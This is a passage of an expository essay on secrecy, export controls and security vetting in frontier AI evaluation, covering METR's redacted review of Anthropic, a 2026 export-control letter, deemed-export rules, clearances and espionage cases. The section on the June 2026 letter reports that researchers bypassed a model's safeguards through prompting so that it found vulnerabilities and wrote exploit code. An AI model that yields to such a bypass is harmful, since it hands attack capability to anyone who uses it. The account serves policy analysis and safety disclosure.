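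Anthropic responded by showing the information to outsiders and letting them publish conclusions. From August to October 2026, it gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the evaluators' main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

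*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The benchmark evidence that METR could publish gave a main estimate of 1.9. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speedup, to 2.9. METR had private evidence to help it choose within that range. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself called this reliance greater than ideal.

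The withheld material also concerned a safety limit. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but wrote in the private version of the same report that it plausibly had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

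Other reviews that year had fewer redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what it points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their text and did neither. But they had worked only from the company's internal report. The November team saw far more, so there was more to redact. A company could avoid redactions by showing evaluators less, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

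Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, rival developers are in the Goldilocks zone because they are skilled enough to use the methods but don't yet have them. Withholding the methods may slow a dangerous race, and it also protects Anthropic's business. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the redactions.

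That defence doesn't fit every case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review in which Anthropic used one of its own models to compare a draft safety assessment with internal records. The model's criticism was that the company had redacted a whole incident, one of the most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. To its credit, Anthropic published the criticism, but it still left the incident out.

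For a researcher, company secrecy is usually easier to live with than state secrecy. A company's confidentiality agreement binds only the people who signed it, so a scientist elsewhere who discovers the same thing may publish it. The government says this is not true of Restricted Data. METR could say where it had lost evidence, while the very existence of a classified report may be secret. Commercial secrets also become outdated quickly, and once rivals have caught up, a company can release a training method without asking anyone's permission.

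State secrecy has safeguards that companies lack, at least on paper. American rules forbid officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, though Kantrowitz mocked that rule as a guide to what secrecy is really for. Companies have no such general rule, and their managers can redact an embarrassing result and call it commercially sensitive.

A legislature can sometimes check redacted findings without making them public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of METR's access but wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Members could then test METR's judgment against the evidence without revealing the methods to rivals. If a security agency got the report instead, it could classify its own analysis, and the public might learn less than METR has already disclosed.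 The agency could not normally classify Anthropic's own data, so the company could still publish it later.

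## Export controls that apply to foreign colleagues

The Commerce Department can use the deemed-export rule to restrict which employees see a company's data, even when no security agency can classify it. Under that rule, an engineer in San Francisco who explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk has exported it to China.

### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods and know-how with possible military uses. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* define "technology" as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Nearly every item in the United States falls under the regulations, but most need no licence. Those that do are usually on the Commerce Control List, which has narrow entries such as technology for producing certain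 pathogens. Employers can share most other unpublished technology with colleagues of almost any nationality.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or when someone describes it to them in speech or writing. Showing them source code, the form of a program that people write and read, also counts, but giving them object code, the form that a computer runs, does not. Sharing a password requires permission if the person sharing it knows it will open controlled files.

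BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British, even when visiting an American laboratory. Refugees and people with US green cards are exempt. The State Department has separate rules for weapons and military technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Under these rules, it counts every citizenship a person has ever held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* points out. BIS would therefore treat an engineer who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian as Canadian, while the State Department would also take the former Chinese citizenship into account.

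An employer needs a licence to share technology with a foreign colleague if sending that technology to the colleague's country would require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the paperwork in its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). For each colleague, the employer supplies a passport, a visa, a résumé, a letter of explanation, and a plan for keeping other technology out of reach. The letter must explain exactly what the person will see and do, and "for research purposes" is too vague. The résumé must list the person's jobs, publications and military service and explain any gaps. BIS says it approves applications unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong people. After approval, the employer reports once a year on the person's visa and job.

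This procedure suits a chip factory, where the employer knows what is in the files, but someone who tests an AI model can't describe in advance what the model will produce.

### The exclusion for fundamental research

Most academic scientists never apply for such licences because the rules exempt research meant for publication. The exemption came out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities. In August 1982, authors withdrew about 100 papers from an optical-engineering conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

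The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, appeared that September. After hearing secret briefings from the intelligence agencies, the panel agreed that the Soviets were acquiring a great deal of Western technology, but found that universities and open science had supplied very little of it.

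The Corson panel wanted the government to classify the most dangerous university research and leave nearly all the rest alone. It also allowed for a small grey area, where a sponsor could exclude researchers from certain countries and ask to see papers early. Research fell into this area only if the field was moving quickly from science to application, the work had direct military uses, the Soviet Union would soon gain a significant military benefit, and no other country was likely to let the same information out. A test of whether a frontier model can attack a power grid would meet the first two conditions today, and perhaps the third with China in place of the Soviet Union. It would probably fail the fourth, since Chinese companies make capable models that anyone can test in the same way.

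President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies that write research contracts, quotes this rule. An agency that doesn't want to classify a project has to leave it open unless a statute restricts it. The Defense Department told its military branches in 2010 to respect this. But the directive applies only to research that the federal government pays for, so it does little for a privately funded safety team at a company.

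That team has to rely on an exclusion in the export regulations themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition isn't limited to universities, so an interpretability group at Anthropic that intends to publish a new method can probably discuss it freely with a Chinese member.

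However, the regulations do cover any technology in a result that a company decides to keep to itself. Companies hold back model weights, training code and most transcripts of weapons tests. If a paper describes a safeguard in general terms but leaves out the prompts that defeat it, the exclusion for published work covers the paper but not the prompts. Even then, a foreign colleague needs a licence only if the withheld part matches something on the control list, and most alignment research is far from matching anything on it.

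The exclusion also covers only the results of research, not the controlled technology used to produce them. If a company lends a university such technology for a study, a Chinese student may need a licence to work with it, even if the resulting paper is public. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that the exclusion no longer applies once they accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of their team. A university group that gets early access to a model by promising that only Americans will use it may therefore need licences it did not need before. Voluntary government review of a paper is less of a problem, provided that the researchers release the work in line with the outcome.

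These rules favour openness, largely regardless of how dangerous the information is. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, anyone can freely share a published method for growing a pathogen, but a company may need a licence to share a less useful method that it has kept confidential.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, which were to use it to defend computer networks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The Amazon researchers' report reached the government.

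On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either of its newest models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy that Bloomberg had seen. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called this the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

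Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then had to repair the safeguards while those employees were locked out of the models. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. The company doesn't publish how many of its staff are foreign, so outsiders can't tell how much expertise it was missing.

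The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was real. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported that an unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in reacting to the government's concerns. Anthropic answered that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

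The case also started with safety research. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in a safeguard, and this eventually made a product unavailable worldwide for nearly three weeks. Other researchers may hesitate to tell officials about small flaws, although there is no evidence yet that anyone has hesitated. Anthropic opened a new channel for outsiders to report such flaws directly to the company.

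### The legal questions

Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, wrote about the order in Just Security on 15 June, when the letter was still secret. His article, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, explains that BIS can privately inform a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS has often sent such "is informed" letters to chip makers about specific Chinese customers. Egan considered this letter unprecedented in scope because it covered all foreigners worldwide, and he could not tell why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected hostility to the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Egan wanted the Commerce Department to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other companies' models would be treated the same way.

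Bloomberg published the letter the next day, but it clarified only which laws Lutnick was using. He cited a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies. The first is an odd basis for cutting off Canadians. On the second, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether he had met the Act's requirements for consultation and public notice.

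A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought BIS didn't have it.

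Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the definition of a release. Customers see a model's answers but never its weights or code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release. The Commerce Department could reply that access eventually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules exempt object code, even though people can work backwards from it to source code with enough effort. The department could argue more narrowly that some individual answers are themselves controlled technology, but Lutnick didn't make that argument in his letter, which put the licence requirement on the models.

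The department had a much stronger case for restricting Anthropic's own foreign staff. The same essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release, and some employees work with the weights directly. Yet these employees were among the first to regain access. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with approved organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the version built for the public.

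### What the withdrawal left open

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented". Anthropic restored access the next day. It had promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and warn quickly about serious flaws.

The withdrawal applied only to these two models, and the department kept its view that it can control access to a model. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, which left a court little to decide. At a hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told House members that such letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that ordinary licences get. He added that companies now know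 the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take the voluntary route in the June executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). He evidently expected companies to remember the letter the next time officials asked them for something.

According to a report in The Information, cited by Just Security, officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, but companies' objections kept the idea out of the executive order. The June letter briefly imposed such a bar at one company. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a control with technical thresholds, and Mayer Brown notes that BIS already has a temporary category for this. Researchers would then know before taking a job which models they might lose access to.

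### A Chinese evaluator at an American company

The ordinary rules restrict fewer people than the June letter did, but they affect weapons tests more. Lin, an invented example, is a Chinese citizen on a work visa in San Francisco who tests whether unreleased models can help people make weapons. Oliver, who is British and also on a work visa, sits opposite.

| Task | Lin | Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published papers on safeguards | No licence | No licence |
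| Alignment or interpretability work on an unreleased model | Normally no licence, unless the Commerce Department controls the model itself | The same |
| Tests that may produce listed technology, such as an unpublished way to grow a dangerous pathogen | A licence first, and no such work until it arrives | Often no licence, because of exceptions for partner countries |
| Tests that may produce military technical data, such as a missile guidance design | Closed, since the State Department's policy is to refuse | Possible with the State Department's permission |

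Tests in the third row cause the most trouble. Suppose Lin asks a model how to grow a pathogen. If it repeats a public textbook, she needs no licence. If it solves a production problem whose solution is unpublished, she may be reading controlled technology, and by then it's too late to apply for a licence. Her employer can't know the answer beforehand, so it has to decide based on what the test is designed to elicit. In practice, that means getting a licence or giving the test to someone else. A test that elicits nothing controlled is legally harmless, so the legal risk grows as models become more capable and the tests become more important.

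The State Department's rules are stricter because no licence will solve the problem. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who wrote the Just Security article, think companies will probably have to exclude Chinese nationals from some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, though not from the models in general. Nuclear weapons design is also off limits to Oliver and any American without a clearance, because it is Restricted Data.

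Excluding Lin from a test also changes how her colleagues work. An American can run it, but he can't show her a controlled answer or describe it to her, because speech counts as a release. Her team has to hold some meetings without her. If she designed the test, she is the person best able to notice that it has gone wrong, but she won't see the results. All the restrictions in the table disappear if she gets a green card, even though her family, friends and travel haven't changed.

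Oliver's position also depends on where he works. If he moves to a British laboratory that has received controlled American technology, the Commerce Department's rules usually let him see it. They also let the laboratory share it with a permanent employee whose only nationality is German. To share it with a Chinese employee, the laboratory generally has to either rely on a British security clearance or screen her for "substantive contacts" with China and keep records that BIS can inspect.

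### Technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel want companies to address these problems with technology control plans, which defence contractors and chip makers have used for decades. Such a plan states who may see which technology and how the company enforces the limits. BIS expects it to include management support, physical and computer security, staff screening, training and self-audits.

Their version for AI companies matches the checks to the damage a person could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models or runs weapons and cyber tests would go through a review of travel, money and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy raw weights or switch off safeguards would face something like the investigation for a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire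 and continuous monitoring. The company would also record prompts to its internal models and their outputs, because a log of opened files would miss controlled information that a model produces but that was never in a file.

This is much better than barring people by passport. Under such a plan, Lin could keep her interpretability project and most of her tests, and the company would need licences for only a few jobs. There is some sign that officials accept this approach. Lutnick's June exemption for foreign employees followed a finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, though he didn't say publicly whether these related to how Anthropic controls its staff.

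The review of contacts is less neutral than it looks. Khawam and Schnabel's idea resembles the regulations on sharing technology abroad, which define substantive contacts to include regular travel to a country such as China and continuing contact with its nationals. A Chinese citizen who regularly visits and phones her parents in China meets both descriptions, and when applied abroad, the rules presume that she poses a risk. A company that copied the definition would be judging people largely by nationality, even if its stated test was conduct, unless its reviewers learned to distinguish family ties from contact with an intelligence handler.

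Logging has drawbacks too. A record of every dangerous answer a model has given would be one of the company's most valuable files to a thief, so it would need protection as strict as the weights. Logging also can't prevent an evaluator from reading a dangerous answer. It only helps the company discover and report the violation afterward.

State employment law is another obstacle. California requires employers who commission certain background reports to tell the person about the inquiry, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, who works against economic espionage at the 2430 Group, told senators that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they don't want to show a suspected agent the report. Khawam and Schnabel propose that the federal government keep the sensitive material and send companies only a recommendation, or that Congress override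 the state procedures for a few roles. Either change would make spies easier to screen out, but an honest researcher with a common surname could lose her job over somebody else's record without learning why.

Companies may also go further than the law requires, because penalties for an illegal export can be severe and rejected applicants seldom complain. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens, including green-card holders, whom the export rules exempt. Even an AI company with a carefully graded plan might decide it's simpler to hire an American for the testing team.

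*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be making such weapons more likely. Weapons evaluations of AI models are one way this could happen. Few people understand both virology and language models, and if lawyers remove some of them from a test, the company may release a model whose dangers a better team would have found. But a disloyal employee could also do the most damage in such a test, because it is designed to extract the model's most harmful knowledge. Even a well-designed plan has to accept either a higher risk of missing dangers or a higher risk from disloyal employees.

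Compliance is hardest for small organisations. Anthropic or Google can pay for compliance lawyers, separate computer systems and a licence application for each person who needs one. A nonprofit with 30 employees that tests models for several companies would have to do the same, perhaps under a different plan for each company. It might also lose months of a foreign specialist's time while BIS considered the application. It could avoid this by hiring only citizens and green-card holders for weapons tests, but it would then have fewer experts to choose from than the company teams whose work it is supposed to check.

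## Clearances, vetting and counter-espionage

A green card frees a foreign researcher from the deemed-export rules, but it doesn't make her eligible for a security clearance. A 1995 executive order reserves clearances for US citizens. Agencies can give a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access to a particular project, but they seldom do. The NSA reportedly considered a clearance rule for cryptography. If the government extended that rule to weapons and cyber evaluations, Lin and Oliver would both lose their tests, even after years as permanent residents.

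### How an American clearance works

USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* points out that people can't apply for a clearance on their own, because a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a job. The government approves contractors that need access to classified information, usually for a government contract. A nonprofit that tests models only for AI companies would therefore have no obvious way to get clearances for its staff, even if they were all citizens.

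The applicant fills in a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. In most cases the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, then checks the answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours and former colleagues. An adjudicator reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance.

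Adjudicators follow 13 guidelines that the Director of National Intelligence signed in December 2016 and that took effect the following June. Under the foreign influence guideline, relatives or property abroad, such as a mother in Shanghai or a flat in Dubai, count against an applicant if a foreign government could use them to apply pressure. The adjudicator considers the country, how close the relationship is and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. The financial guideline covers unpaid debts, which can make an applicant more open to bribery, and unexplained wealth, which may come from bribes. The guidelines on conduct cover crime, drugs and honesty. Honesty matters most, because lying on the form often hurts an application more than whatever the applicant was hiding. Recreational cannabis use can be a problem even in states that allow it, such as California, because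 federal law still forbids it.

The guidelines tell adjudicators to consider the whole person but to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. An applicant can therefore fail without having done anything wrong. Rejected applicants get written reasons and can appeal within the government. They have little chance in court, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally leave the merits of these decisions to the executive branch.

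Security clearances take months to obtain. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for contractors' Top Secret cases in late 2025 and 156 days for Secret ones, counting only the fastest 90 percent. By September 2026 the government had switched to averaging all cases, and ClearanceJobs reported 243 days for Top Secret, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudication. USFCR gives the government's target as 75 days in total.

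Investigations have become faster. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a progress report from the officials who oversee vetting reform, reports 57 days for the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret investigations, the best result in over a decade. Much of the queue is now waiting for adjudication. All these figures need some caution, because *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers, cites a 2025 review by Congress's auditors that found 86 percent of agencies' timing data inaccurate.

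Agencies lose recruits during the wait for security clearance, though few publish how many. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An AI specialist with another offer may not wait eight months for clearance.

Investigators used to recheck clearance holders every five or ten years, but computers now search criminal, financial and other records continuously and alert an official when they find a possible concern. Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that contractors have complained about how officials handle these alerts and want DCSA to publish more data on the process.

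### What UK AISI asks of its staff

In its job advertisements from 2024 and 2025, UK AISI asked for much less. New staff had to pass a criminal-record check and the British government's baseline check, which covers identity, the right to work and recent employment. The institute strongly preferred people who could also pass a Counter-Terrorist Check, for which officials normally expect about three years' residence in Britain. It required higher clearances only for certain posts and encouraged people of any nationality to apply.

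British rules depend more on residence than citizenship, because officials mainly want to check a person's past. An Indian engineer who has lived in London for six years can often get a Security Check, the level that gives regular access to secret material. After six years in San Francisco, she could not get the ordinary American equivalent. Some British posts are open only to citizens, and a recent arrival may have to wait or take different work. Still, UK AISI can work closely with intelligence agencies and recruit from abroad, which would be much harder for an American office that required a clearance for every post.

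### Klaus Fuchs and the limits of vetting

British vetting of foreigners also produced one of the worst failures in counter-espionage. Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local police that Fuchs was a communist. The police passed this on to MI5, the British security service, which gave it little weight because it came from the Nazis.

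In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls recruited Fuchs for bomb research. MI5 had some doubts, but officials let him in because the project needed him. That year Fuchs offered his help to Soviet intelligence. When he joined the American project in late 1943, General Groves's staff relied on British assurances instead of investigating him themselves. In June 1945 he handed a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. After the war MI5 reviewed him again and left him in a senior post at Harwell, the British atomic research centre.

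Vetting never caught Fuchs. American codebreakers found references to him in old Soviet cables in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway estimates that without its spies the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1951 or 1952 rather than 1949. Espionage was therefore a real threat, and the misjudgment of Fuchs's vetting file contributed to that gain of two or three years.

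A citizenship rule would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, but not Theodore Hall, who was born in New York and was 19 when he gave the Soviets information about the same bomb. Hall acted on his own convictions and had no foreign relatives who could be used to pressure him.

Stricter screening has a cost because spies are so rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council worked through the case of a lie-detector test given to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10, about 1,600 honest employees fail as well. The chance that a person who fails is a spy is

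8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5 percent

and 2 spies pass. The council was assuming a fairly accurate test. A background investigation collects far more evidence than a polygraph, but the arithmetic is the same. An employer can use a warning sign as a reason to look further, but one that dismisses everybody who shows it will lose many loyal people for each spy it removes.

### Oppenheimer's hearing and Qian's departure

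Robert Oppenheimer's file also recorded communist associations, the kind of evidence MI5 discounted in Fuchs's case. His brother, his wife and several friends had belonged to the Communist Party. During the war, Army counter-intelligence officers followed him, opened his mail, listened to his telephone calls and advised against clearing him. Groves ordered them to clear him anyway in July 1943 because he thought the project couldn't do without him.

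After the war Oppenheimer chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons programme. In 1949 the committee advised against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and a three-member board heard his case the following April and May. The charges covered his old associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

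Secrecy made it possible to treat Oppenheimer unfairly at his hearing. The board had read his FBI file, but his lawyers had not. His lead counsel, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. *American Prometheus* (2005), by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, describes how the FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed summaries to the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract would have run out. In December 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

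Officials already knew most of the facts about Oppenheimer's past when they cleared him in 1943. By the time he lost his clearance in 1954, his advice had made him powerful enemies and the government no longer needed him. Nobody has measured how many other advisers became more careful afterwards. An AI evaluator with a clearance would be open to similar pressure, since officials might treat an old friendship as a more serious concern after an unwelcome finding about a favoured model.

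The Army refused to clear David Bohm, one of Oppenheimer's students at Berkeley, for Los Alamos because of his politics. It also classified his doctoral research on the scattering of nuclear particles because the bomb project needed it, so Bohm could no longer consult his notes or write his thesis. Berkeley gave him the degree in 1943 after Oppenheimer vouched for the work.

Qian Xuesen's case had larger consequences. Qian came to America from China in 1935, studied at MIT and Caltech, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the war he did classified rocket research with a clearance, and in 1949 he applied for US citizenship. The government revoked his clearance in June 1950 because the FBI suspected he had joined a communist group in Pasadena in 1938, which he denied.

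Qian could not continue most of his research without a clearance, so he decided to return to China. Customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officers held him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation as a communist but stopped him from leaving because he knew too much. He taught at Caltech for five years under restrictions on his movements. The United States let him go in August 1955, during talks with China in Geneva over the return of American prisoners.

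The five-year delay was supposed to make Qian's knowledge less useful, and some of it must have become outdated. But he also knew how to train engineers and organise a laboratory. In 1956 the Chinese government put him in charge of its first missile institute, and ten years later China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Soviet advisers supplied missiles and designs until 1960, and other scientists had also returned from the West, so China would probably have built missiles without him, but more slowly. Iris Chang, who wrote the biography *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no convincing evidence that he had ever spied for China.

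Stricter vetting would have kept out Fuchs, but vetting also drove away Qian. A government that thinks only of the spies it may admit will underestimate what it loses when an expert it rejected goes to work for a rival. For AI, that loss could come sooner than it did with Qian, because a researcher who loses access to a model can usually take another job within weeks.

### Two cases at AI companies

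The best-documented theft from an American AI company so far is small compared with Fuchs's. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. In 2022 he began copying files about the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account while secretly working with two technology companies in China, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A senior FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

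In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

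The second case is still open. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed confidential research and dealings with the government. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. The company told the FBI and installed a camera, which a few days later filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and OpenAI engineer, looking behind the television. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. The criminal complaint does not state a purpose for the recordings, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

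Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, not with espionage. The charge carries up to five years in prison. At the time of the arrest, neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence of a leak (Forlini, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, 2026). Prosecutors later told a judge that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and the judge ordered him held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). Prosecutors also alleged that a Saudi military official had paid for the flights on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). In late November he was free on bond, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying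 on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). No court has ruled on whether he did it or on whose behalf.

Background checks at hiring would have done little about Ding, who started stealing three years after he joined. Alfozan had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had spent five years at Meta. If the allegations are true, a thorough review of his foreign contacts might have raised questions, but a search of the room uncovered the device. Neither man is accused of taking model weights or safety research. The two cases are good evidence that AI companies need to guard against their own staff, but they only weakly support using clearances to do so.

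### Help from the government and proposals for more

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees can't enter. Anthropic told investors that people have applied for its jobs under false identities, that it expects more to do so, and that foreign states and competitors could pressure its staff.

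In NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships through which they may help AI companies with vetting. An employer can check a résumé and search public records, but only the government would know whether an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. The memorandum doesn't specify which jobs this vetting would cover or whether a rejected applicant could learn the reason. A researcher whom a company quietly drops after a call from the FBI may get neither the written reasons nor the appeal available to someone who fails a clearance investigation.

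Companies can decline the help with vetting, but the same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Declining wouldn't obviously count as acting against them, though a company with large government contracts has a reason to accept.

The memorandum also creates an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside the government, whom agencies can call on for help. Crowell points out that nobody has explained how the reserve would work or whether companies that want government business will feel obliged to lend their staff. If members need clearances, they will still be bound by the duties attached to those clearances when they return to their universities and companies.

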